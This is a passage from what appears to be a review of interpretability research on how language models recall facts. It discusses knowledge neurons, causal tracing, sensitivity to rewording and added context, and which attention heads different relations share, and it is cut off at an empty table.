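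Another of their experiments, however, suggests that inconsistent facts have neurons in common across phrasings. They gave each neuron a new score, 0.7 times its average over all phrasings minus 0.3 times its standard deviation. This strongly favours neurons that matter in several phrasings. With eight phrasings, a neuron that contributes to only one scores just below zero.

Erasing the neurons with the highest new scores in LLaMA3-8b removed 34% of the answers to inconsistent facts for the original phrasing and 30% for the others. It also changed 12% of the answers to unrelated questions and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 9%. Erasing every neuron found for any phrasing removed 40% of the answers to the other phrasings, but it changed half of the unrelated answers and roughly doubled perplexity, so some of the lost answers were probably due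 to general damage to the model.

The lists made from single phrasings therefore seem to have missed many shared neurons. Phrasing changes which neurons contribute most to an answer, but the evidence doesn't show that the model stores the fact separately for each phrasing.

### The layer that causal tracing identifies

Whole layers might be more stable than single neurons. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, a paper about a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) ran causal tracing on several phrasings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. They used only prompts that the model completed with the intended answer, Paris or Seattle.

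| Prompt | Layer identified |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |

These few examples were hand-picked to demonstrate the tool. Benz and colleagues found similar variation for other facts, but they also report that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model and that the variation needs deeper study. The layers in the table are close to layer 15, where Meng and colleagues found the average peak. The examples are therefore compatible with a claim about the middle of the network, but they are a reason not to choose a single layer based on one prompt, as someone might do before editing a fact.

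The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Because no position in the transformer can read later tokens, the model computes the same vectors for those words in both prompts, at every layer. The four-layer gap must therefore come from how later positions use those vectors or from the random noise that causal tracing adds, not from the model building its representation of the tower at a different depth. If several neighbouring layers have nearly equal effects, even a small change can move the maximum from one to another.

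Rewording can also introduce clues to the answer, which may let a model guess part of it without using the subject. Converting the model's vectors directly into vocabulary scores showed that when the Space Needle prompts ended in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely tokens at layer 2 or 3. Benz and colleagues attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle". In a version that mentioned "downtown" earlier and ended in "the iconic Space Needle of", the early signal disappeared, though tracing still pointed to layer 14.

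### Text before the prompt

Changing the words after the subject can't affect the enrichment of the subject's vector, so testing whether enrichment is robust requires changing the text before the subject. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intrusion Pathway* by placing irrelevant text in front of factual prompts in five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In their running example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1.

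Enrichment hardly changed when Kukreja and colleagues added the irrelevant text. The MLP outputs at the subject still favoured words associated with that subject over words associated with another subject, and the strength of this preference was effectively unchanged. The same early MLP blocks at the subject also mattered by similar amounts in both cases. Depending on the model, removing their outputs lowered the logit of the right answer by 3.10 to 5.46 without the extra text and by 3.05 to 4.60 when an unrelated fact came first.

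The difference arose in the attention heads that write to the final position. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attending to new text leaves less attention for the original prompt. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant text and reduces the rest evenly, its contribution from the original prompt shrinks by 30%, provided the vectors it reads stay the same. Kukreja and colleagues identified a small group of heads that behaved broadly in this way. What these heads read from the irrelevant text had almost no direct effect on the right answer's logit. The loss came mainly from smaller contributions from the subject, the relation and the final position.

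They then replaced the attention outputs at the final position, across the middle third of the layers, with those from the prompt without the extra text. According to their summary, this restored 41–90% of the lost logit, but their detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B don't fit that range. In that model, adding an unrelated fact before the prompt raised the right answer's logit by 0.515 on average, so there was no average loss to restore. A long irrelevant passage did lower the logit, and the replacement restored none of that loss, although the estimate is very uncertain.

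A fall in the right answer's logit also overstates how much the extra text changes the model's preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting an unrelated fact before the prompt lowered the right answer's logit by 1.450, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.275 because the competitor's logit fell too.

Unlike the comparison of knowledge neurons, this study includes a reliability check on its selection. Kukreja and colleagues ranked the heads separately on random halves of the factual recall data. The rankings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, so the ranking depends very little on which facts they used.

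In these results, the circuit's components stay largely the same when the prompt is reworded, but their contributions change. A researcher who kept only components above a fixed threshold could easily miss this, because heads that fell just below the threshold would drop out and the circuit's structure would seem to have changed.

### When rewording changes the answer

Measurements of accuracy can't show whether a circuit has changed, because an answer can change even if the components behind it hardly do. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a logit of 5.0 and "Rome" 4.9. If a new phrasing lowers Paris to 4.8 and leaves Rome unchanged, the model answers Rome, although the same components may be doing almost the same work. In the erasure test, by contrast, LLaMA3-8b still gave the right answer to 96% of the other phrasings of inconsistent facts after the neurons that mattered most for one phrasing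 were erased.

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, looked at both the models' answers and their internal activity. They added a single polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting word to the end of each question. Their 900 questions came from benchmarks of school science, arithmetic word problems and academic subjects, so only some of them test factual recall. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, by 7% to 36% of its original level, though the fall was not statistically significant in one model. Polite words lowered it in five. In these tests, the models had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

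Shimgekar and colleagues built attribution graphs for three small models, which estimate how features inside the model influence its answer. They measured how much each node's activation varied as the word added to the prompt changed, and called the quarter that varied least "core" nodes and the quarter that varied most "variant" nodes. On the science questions, variant nodes' average activation rose by 108% with polite words and by 163% with the most offensive ones. Core nodes became 32–42% less active, but this was significant only for the two most offensive groups of words. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that added words may divert computation from stable reasoning to prompt-sensitive pathways.

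The activation results are weak evidence that the model retrieves the answer differently when the prompt is reworded, because a node counts as variant if its activation varies. Some of the most active features corresponded to the added word, with separate features for "banana" and "please". A model has to process an extra word, so new activity doesn't show that retrieval changed.

The nodes' estimated influence on the answer is better evidence because it was not used in the selection. The influence of variant nodes rose by 17% to 70% on the science questions, but on the academic questions it fell with random and mildly insulting words. A clearer test of whether the components behind a correct answer had changed would compare graphs only for questions that a model answers correctly both with and without the extra word.

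### Prompts that contradict the stored fact

A false statement in the prompt creates a more direct conflict, because the model can either recall the fact or copy the statement. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied this conflict in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, using prompts that, for example, claimed that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts.

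To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues converted each head's output into logits and calculated the difference between its contributions to the stored answer and to the answer in the prompt. They did this on 200 examples, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. Heads' roles varied between batches, but some consistently favoured one kind of answer. In Pythia-1.4b, the team selected head 7 of layer 15 as a memory head, which promoted the stored answer, and head 14 of layer 19 as an in-context head, which promoted the answer in the prompt.

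Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 made the model give the answer from the prompt in 88% of cases and the stored answer in only 4%. This shows that a single head can control which answer the model gives on these prompts. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on that head, because a negative factor reverses the head's output rather than removing it. Promoting the stored answer was harder, and Yu and colleagues caution that these heads' mechanism may not generalise well.

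All of these prompts used the same question format. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural part of the study on 31 models and found that the result depends heavily on the format. They kept the false statement and changed only the question after it, testing five formats with 2,000 prompts each. In Qwen3-14B, the preference for the stored answer was 0% with the original question-and-answer format, 71% with "The capital of Poland is" and 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

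This range of 95 percentage points was the largest found. The range was only 6.6 to 16.4 points in the GPT-2 models, but 89.8 in the largest Pythia model. Gaps in the models' knowledge of capitals can't explain most of this variation, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters completed at least 85% of the capital prompts correctly when there was no false statement.

Irrelevant text also affected how often models answered from the prompt, but not in a consistent direction. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, a 128-token passage raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters, it lowered that share by 38.8 percentage points.

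These figures measure the models' answers, so they don't show which components produced them. A different question format could bring in different heads, or it could change the balance between the same memory and in-context heads. The internal evidence in the replication is too coarse to distinguish these possibilities. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the final position's vector into vocabulary scores after each layer and found that, in every model family, a clear preference for one answer emerged only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with the standard account of recall, in which extraction happens late, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible.

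The heads' roles may change as well. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Li, Chen and Tong that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. If that is common, "memory head" describes only what a head does on one kind of prompt. Reversing head 7 of layer 15 in Pythia-1.4b under the other four question formats would directly test whether it keeps its role.

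## Whether the test prompts measure recall at all

Researchers studying recall usually assume that a model has recalled a fact if it completes the prompt correctly. But a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have recalled her birthplace or guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated such cases and found that causal tracing gives different results for them.

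### Four kinds of completion

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four things a model may be doing when it completes a prompt:

- In generic language modelling, the next word isn't a fact at all, as in the middle of an ordinary sentence.
- In guesswork, the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but without confidence.
- In heuristics recall, the model is confident, but because of a surface cue such as the form of a person's name.
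- In exact fact recall, the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it.

GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 each had a separate dataset, because one model may have memorised a fact that another has to guess. The factual prompts used several templates for each of seven relations, such as place of birth. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five templates, and as a guess if it was in the top three for only one.

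Three tests looked for surface cues. The first checked whether the answer overlapped with the subject's name. The second had the model complete sentences such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether the answer was among the top ten predictions. The third replaced the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and checked whether the answer still ranked in the top ten, which would mean that the rest of the prompt's wording was enough to suggest it.

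Exact-recall prompts had to pass all these checks, and the model had to answer them correctly and confidently. Their subjects also had to average at least 1,000 Wikipedia page views, a rough sign that the training data covered them well enough. Guesswork prompts were about subjects below that threshold. For heuristics recall, Saynova and colleagues invented the subjects, so the model had no fact to recall. GPT-2 XL still ranked "Ukraine" among its top answers for the citizenship of the invented "Serok Nuvrome" in six phrasings of the prompt. The generic prompts were the openings of Wikipedia sentences.

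They also examined the 1,209 prompts from Meng and colleagues' dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a sample often used in studies of recall. They found a possible surface cue in 510 of them, most often in the wording. About 365 concerned subjects below the page-view threshold, and only about 478 passed both checks. Some of those 478 could still be guesses, because the dataset has only one phrasing per fact and they therefore could not test the model's confidence. A few prompts were faulty. One described a medical association's expertise as "not in the field of", but the dataset counted "medicine" as the correct answer.

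The checks show that a cue was available in 510 prompts, but they don't show whether the model used it instead of recall. A model may recall that Giuseppe Angeli is Italian even though his name also suggests it.

### What causal tracing finds for each kind

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts of each kind and also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout experiment. The results below are for GPT-2 XL, but tracing in the two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

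| Kind of completion | Prompts in the dataset | Where restoring MLP outputs has the most effect | Fall in probability without attention to the subject | Fall in probability without attention to the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | 1,000 | Final position, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | 3,282 | Final position, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | 8,352 | No position stands out | Almost none | At most 20% |
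| Exact fact recall | 1,322 | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | 15–45% |

Only exact recall showed the clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. This supports Meng and colleagues' account but narrows it to prompts where the model probably knows the fact. Attention to the subject also mattered more for exact recall than in Geva and colleagues' sample, where blocking it cut the probability by up to 60%. The relation tokens seemed to matter somewhat less than in that sample. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures average over exact recall and guesswork. That is plausible, but Geva and colleagues' figure for the relation tokens, 35–45%, falls within Saynova and colleagues' range for exact recall.

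The four sets of prompts differ in more than whether the model recalls a fact. Exact-recall prompts are about well-known subjects and heuristics prompts are about subjects that don't exist, so the peak may be missing only because the model has nothing stored about an invented name. A better comparison would use well-known people for both kinds of prompt. When the answer seemed to come from a person's name, blocking attention to the name lowered the answer's probability only slightly, although such an answer has to depend on the name somehow. Saynova and colleagues say this unexplained result needs deeper analysis.

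### What an average can hide

When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts, the average showed the same peak at the last subject token as in earlier work, even though the heuristics and guesswork prompts, two thirds of the sample, didn't show it clearly on their own. They claim only that an average can support a conclusion that is wrong for most of the sample, not that this explains the earlier results.

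An average can also show a pattern that occurs in no single prompt. In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, restoring a middle-layer site recovers 0.20 of probability in 60 prompts, and restoring a late site recovers none. In the other 40, the late site recovers 0.15 and the middle-layer site recovers none. The averages are 0.12 for the middle-layer site and 0.06 for the late site, although no prompt shows recovery at both.

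| Prompts | Effect at the middle-layer site | Effect at the late site |
|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts | 0.20 | 0 |
| 40 prompts | 0 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 100 | (60 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 0.12 | (40 × 0.15) ÷ 100 = 0.06 |

The average looks like a circuit with two sites, a strong one in the middle and a weaker one later, but no prompt uses both. A hundred prompts that each had effects of 0.12 and 0.06 would give the same map. Adding more prompts would only make the same average more precise. Plotting the two effects against each other for every prompt would reveal the problem.

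Averages in percentage points also give more weight to prompts the model answers with high probability, because the noise can remove more probability from them. Exact-recall prompts therefore dominated the average in the mixed set. When Saynova and colleagues divided each effect by the probability lost, to put every prompt on the same scale, the peak at the last subject token was weaker. They suggest that a difference between the maps with and without this division may indicate a mixed sample.

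A small neural network trained on individual causal traces identified the right kind of prompt in 72–78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The kinds therefore differ in individual traces as well as on average, although about a quarter of the traces resembled those of another kind.

### Whether the same methods find grammar in the same place

Even if every prompt in a sample tests recall, a method may find something that isn't specific to facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They took Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons and applied it to grammar, using GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides.

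In "Carl cures those horses", the plural noun requires "those" rather than "that". Niu and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributed to the right word and kept the few that mattered across many sentences. In BERT, they found the same neuron in layer 9 for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the same neuron in layer 10 for most nouns paired with "this" or "that".

Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words, but also of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns without requiring one. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Zeroing neurons of this kind changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

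Most of the grammar neurons in BERT were in the top layers, where the same method also finds neurons for facts. The location of the factual neurons is therefore no evidence that they do anything specific to facts. The method may find mostly top-layer neurons whatever the task, perhaps because those neurons affect the output most directly.

Niu and colleagues go further and suggest that facts and grammar may share one mechanism, in which MLPs store patterns of words rather than knowledge. Finding both in the same layers doesn't establish this, because a layer contains thousands of neurons and different tasks can use different ones. The similarity is also weaker in GPT-2 than in BERT. They scored how closely neurons' contributions matched across prompts, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In BERT, agreement between determiners (words like "those") and nouns scored 0.55 to 0.67, within the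 range for factual relations (0.21 to 0.87). In GPT-2, it scored 0.15 to 0.24, below every factual relation they list.

These results don't rule out a role for MLPs in recall, and the causal tracing results in the same paper are more favourable to the standard account. For facts in GPT-2 XL, Niu and colleagues reproduced the average pattern of early MLP effects, later attention effects and a weaker MLP effect at the later site. The pattern disappeared for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effects at around layer 25. Niu and colleagues point out that many individual facts don't show the usual pattern either, but on average the method gives different results for facts and grammar.

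Subject–verb agreement is a particularly useful control because the model has to use the subject to choose between "is" and "are" but doesn't need to recall any fact about the subject. Saynova and colleagues' generic prompts are a weaker control because the subject hardly affects the next word, so restoring the subject can have little effect on the prediction.

### How the usual filters shape the sample

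Before tracing, researchers usually discard some prompts, most often those the model answers incorrectly. Geva and colleagues applied this filter to each model separately, so they tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on different sets of facts. The filter keeps lucky guesses and removes wrong answers that the model may have produced in the same way as right ones.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) examines those wrong answers in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. LLaMA answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly. The paper sorts the wrong answers by how much the model's predictions changed when it could not attend to the subject. In 1,406 cases, they changed more than they did for the average correct answer. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city closely associated with him.

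These 1,406 wrong answers relied on much the same layers and positions as correct answers, whereas the other wrong answers relied far less on the subject. The sorting partly guarantees this result for attention, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of corrupting the subject's vector, which they treat as independent confirmation, is only partly independent, because that vector can influence the final position only through attention. The size of the subject's vector is better evidence. It was nearly the same for correct answers and the 1,406 wrong ones, but in the middle layers it was about 5% smaller for the other wrong answers.

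If Cheang and colleagues are right, a circuit found using only prompts the model answers correctly retrieves strong associations with the subject, whether or not they are true. Selecting prompts this way also favours famous subjects. LLaMA answered 52% of prompts correctly for the most popular of three groups of subjects, but only 5% for the least popular.

A correct answer is even weaker evidence of recall when a model can reason in text before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of asking where Oasis played their first show. A model could infer the answer from the band's Manchester origin and what it knows about the Boardwalk, a club there, without recalling the fact. Prompts that require the answer as the very next token prevent this kind of written reasoning.

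That requirement is one reason many studies keep only single-token answers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long answers with TunedLens, an existing tool that converts the vector at each layer into a prediction. The study also kept only correct answers. Single-token answers first appeared at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer appeared at around layer 25 in both. A claim about the depth of recall based on single-token answers such as "Paris" may therefore not hold for longer ones such as "New York City".

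Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer is harder because the model has to anticipate the rest. Places with one-token names may also be better known, so part of the gap may come from familiarity rather than length. Some researchers avoid the filter by testing only the first piece of a longer name, as Geva and colleagues did with "Wash" for "Washington". This keeps more facts, but the first piece can be ambiguous. In Saynova and colleagues' dataset, one of Llama 2's answers for an invented Korean name is "South", which could begin "South Korea" or "South Africa".

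Keeping only high-confidence prompts makes the standard pattern look cleaner. Saynova and colleagues' main results come from the prompts in each set where the model's answer had the highest probability. In the prompts where it had the lowest, the final position had larger effects. The researchers suggest that either their test of confidence needs improvement or models work differently when their answers have low probability.

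Their confidence test also requires an answer to persist across several rewordings of the prompt. That is reasonable for identifying recall, but it would bias a test of whether circuits still work when prompts are reworded, because it removes many of the facts whose circuits might not. It also leaves few facts to study, since the 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts.

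## Whether different relations share components

Even a prompt that does test recall tests it for only one relation. Geva and colleagues argue that attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute of the subject. Their account could hold for every relation even if one group of heads extracts capitals and another extracts sports. In that case, a circuit found with "The capital of France is" would reveal little about which components complete "Tom Brady plays the sport of".

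### How partial contributions select an answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue that models usually reach the answer by adding up several contributions, most of which would not be enough alone. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They included only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, and it usually ranked first.

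Their method, direct logit attribution, calculates how much a component's output at the final position adds to each token's logit. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could also split each head's contribution into a part read from the subject tokens and a part read from the relation tokens. They used the ratio of the two parts, averaged over prompts with the same relation, to sort the heads:

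- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote attributes of the subject, such as "Italy" or "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads fall between these limits and do some of both.

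The MLP blocks at the final position behave much like relation heads, raising the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how two incomplete contributions can together select one answer. The subject in the prompt is the Colosseum, and the requested attribute is first its country and then its city.

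| Candidate | From subject heads | From relation heads ("country") | Total ("country") | From relation heads ("city") | Total ("city") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the prompt asks for the country, the subject heads alone leave Italy tied with Rome, and the relation heads alone leave it tied with Spain. Together they put Italy 3 logits ahead of both. If these were the only four tokens, Italy's probability would be 0.48 with either group alone and 0.91 with both.

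Real predictions contain traces of this process. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia-2.8b ranked "football" first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. "Golf" and "baseball" fit the relation, while "quarterback" fits the subject.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Chughtai and colleagues excluded several answer-suppressing components from this calculation. The figures also cover only direct effects, so they leave out what a component contributes by passing information to other components.

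Measuring the logit difference between two countries largely cancels contributions to the whole category of countries. A researcher who uses this metric when patching between two subjects could therefore miss the relation heads and final-position MLPs, which supply about half of the logit.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured the model's loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. They left the indirect effects in place because later components often compensate when an earlier one is removed. The table gives the increase in loss for four of the eight relations they report.

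| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Removing any group increased the loss for every relation, but by widely different proportions. Removing relation heads had the largest effect for countries and the smallest for macronutrients. The dataset has only 6 to 15 subjects per relation, so some of these differences may come from the choice of examples. The starting loss also varied between relations, which makes percentages easier to compare within a row than between rows.

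### What carries over to a new relation

When the subject comes before the relation, its enrichment is the same for every relation, because the model has no access to the relation at that point. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first and could affect the enrichment.

Subject heads are shared across relations in a weaker sense. Some promote the same attribute whatever the relation. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Judged by its activity, this head would count as shared between the sport and country relations, but it helps the model only with sport.

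The number of relations a subject head can help with depends on which facts it promotes. In Pythia-2.8b, head 17 of layer 22 promotes basketball but no other sport. Head 2 of layer 17 promotes many facts about countries, including their cities and currencies, so it could contribute to several relations about countries, but probably little to unrelated ones such as a food's macronutrients.

Relation heads vary more from one relation to another, but some are shared. For example, head 31 of layer 13 is important for both sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues found that the tokens it promoted most strongly across 10,000 more varied factual prompts mostly concerned places and positions. They suggest that it promotes sports because a word like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". If so, the two relations share this head because their vocabulary overlaps,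 which does not show that the model treats them as similar.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Lv, Chen and Zhang found a similar mixture of general and specialised heads in GPT-2 Small. They built 225 prompts asking for a capital, using 15 countries and 15 templates. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about various countries and measured the direct effect on the correct capital's logit.

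Head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 had the largest positive effects. Both attend mainly to the country and copy its name to the final position. The layer 9 head also partly converts the country to its capital. Even when Lv and colleagues applied its weights to a country's initial token vector, before any enrichment, some of the results were capitals. This head was active mainly on prompts about countries, whereas the layer 10 head was active on many tasks, including some that depend only on information in the prompt.

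In the rest of Lv and colleagues' account, MLPs amplify or erase the outputs of individual heads, and a late MLP then moves the prediction from "France" towards "Paris". They report that this sequence generally held for a second relation, between products and their developers, and in larger models including Llama-2 7B. The sequence was therefore more general than the layer 9 head, although two relations are a small sample. The head's activity on country prompts also doesn't show that it is specific to capitals, since it might help when the prompt asks for a country's language.

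The two studies seem to disagree about the late MLPs. Lv and colleagues credit them with turning the country into its capital, while Chughtai and colleagues found that they raise the scores of capitals in general. Part of the conflict may come from how Lv and colleagues used a regression to approximate the MLP's output. They described it as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs and the incoming residual stream, plus an intercept that represents the MLP's own contribution to the task. If the intercept is the same for every country, as in an ordinary regression, it can't distinguish Paris from Rome by itself. That distinction would have to come from the country's name, which is already in the residual stream. Both studies would then have found that the MLPs' contribution depends on the relation and only a little on the subject.

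### Whether the relation decides which heads read the subject

If subject heads promote the same attributes whatever relation the prompt contains, different relations can share those heads, and only the other components have to change. Geva and colleagues instead describe heads that use the relation to extract the required attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that clearly worked this way, all involving countries. One of these, head 2 of layer 17, attended more to the subject when the prompt called for a country or city.

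Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the relation strongly influenced which heads read the subject. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on facts that change over time. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus. Five completed examples preceded each prompt.

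Niwa and colleagues measured how each layer's attention from the final position to the last subject token was divided among its heads. They then replaced the relation with another of the same length and calculated how much the division changed:

change = ½ × Σ |head's new share − head's old share|

If one head's share falls from 80% to 30% and another's rises from 20% to 70%, the change is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. Replacing the relation produced a larger change than replacing the year at every layer of all four models. That comparison alone is an easy test to pass, because replacing the year does not change the kind of attribute the model has to recall.

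The ablation that followed gives stronger evidence. Niwa and colleagues used some subject–relation pairs to select the 10% of heads whose attention to the last subject token changed most with the relation, after subtracting the change caused by a different year. They then tested these heads on other pairs by deleting only what the heads carried from the last subject token to the final position. This changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model.

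Removing too many important heads would disrupt recall even if those heads didn't respond to the relation. Heads that read a lot from the subject are also more likely to be selected, because an attention weight of 0.01 can't fall much. Niwa and colleagues therefore compared the selected heads with random heads from the same layers whose contributions matched in size. Removing the random heads changed only 8% to 12% of predictions, and removing heads that responded mainly to the year changed 2% to 5%.

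The matched control makes it unlikely that the size of the heads' contributions explains the result. But the result does not show that each relation has its own heads. The selection averaged over relations, so a head that reads the subject for two relations and ignores it for a third would also be selected. The difference from Chughtai and colleagues' finding could have several causes, including the newer models, the examples before the prompt and the use of facts that vary over time.

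The relation also affected the balance between two shared routes from the year to the answer. In one route, information about the year moved to the subject tokens and then to the final position. In the other, it moved directly to the final position, where the MLPs turned it into a preference for one object. Niwa and colleagues blocked each route in turn and measured how much the other raised the right answer's logit relative to that of an answer from another year. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for the position a person held, but only 20% to 46% for the sports team a person belonged to.

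The subject route is also evidence that enrichment can depend on earlier text. Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the last subject token from a prompt with one year and patched it into the same prompt with a different year. This raised the logit of the object correct for the first year, lowered the logit of the object correct for the second, and hardly affected objects from other years. A relation placed before the subject might change the subject's vector similarly, but their prompts always put the relation after the subject, so they did not test this.

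### Why some relations are easier to isolate

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues proposed a simple test of how a model handles a relation. For each relation, they looked for one matrix W and one vector b that would turn the subject's vector into the object's:

object vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

If the linear approximation works for capitals, the same W and b convert France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The approximation works well for some relations and poorly for others. Chughtai and colleagues connect this test to individual heads. Once a head's attention is fixed, its output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, apart from some normalisation, so a subject head can perform this kind of conversion directly. A relation that depends more on later MLPs need not fit a linear formula. A good fit doesn't identify the heads involved, and the model may still contain the facts when the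 fit is poor.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) asked what makes a relation easy to recognise from the activity of attention heads. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output just before the model produced the object. The probe had to distinguish 16 relations after training on five examples of each. The study covered three Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

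The results for Llama-3.1-8B varied greatly between relations. Precision in the table is how often the probe was right when it predicted a relation. The third column counts the relation's different objects in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The last column gives the average number of Wikidata relations that directly link a subject and object of this kind.

| Relation | Precision | Possible objects | Relations linking the same pair |
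|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 98.8% | 88 | 1.00 |
| Crosses (for example, a river) | 87.9% | 15,572 | 1.09 |
| Follows (in a series) | 65.9% | 1,706,612 | 1.94 |
| Mother | 43.9% | 371,609 | 2.00 |
| Spouse | 40.1% | 826,642 | 2.03 |

Precision tended to be lower for relations with more possible objects and for those whose subjects and objects had other links. Neither property fully explains the differences in precision. "Follows" has over four times as many possible objects as "mother" but much higher precision. The probe may have done badly on "mother" and "spouse" partly because the 16 relations also included "child", so it had to distinguish three kinds of family tie.

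The probe was also more precise for relations where it relied on fewer heads. Popovič and Färber ranked heads by their influence on the probe's decision and counted how many accounted for 95% of the total. They report how precision varied with the number of possible objects and, separately, with the number of heads. These results link objects to heads only indirectly, so they don't establish that models use fewer heads for more specific relations. The head count also describes the trained probe, which may not use a head that the model needs if another head provides the same signal.

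Another of their results fits the distinction between subject and relation heads. In an easier test with five relations, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 91.1% accurate when it could use everything the heads wrote, but only 64.6% accurate when it was limited to what the heads read from the subject's last token. Much of the information that identifies the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

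### Removing one relation's components and testing another

Ablation can directly test whether relations share heads. If the heads that matter for capitals are also necessary for other relations, removing them should lower accuracy on those relations too. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) identified heads from their weights, without running the model on any prompts, and then carried out such a test.

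Researchers calculated which tokens each attention head would promote if it read a given token. For the relation between countries and capitals, a head's score was the share of country–capital pairs in which the capital was among the tokens it promoted most strongly, usually the top ten. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero and tested the model on that relation and on other tasks.

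These are the accuracies for Pythia 12B on three factual relations and two language tasks:

| Relation whose heads were removed | Before removal | After removal | After removing random heads | Other tasks before | Other tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
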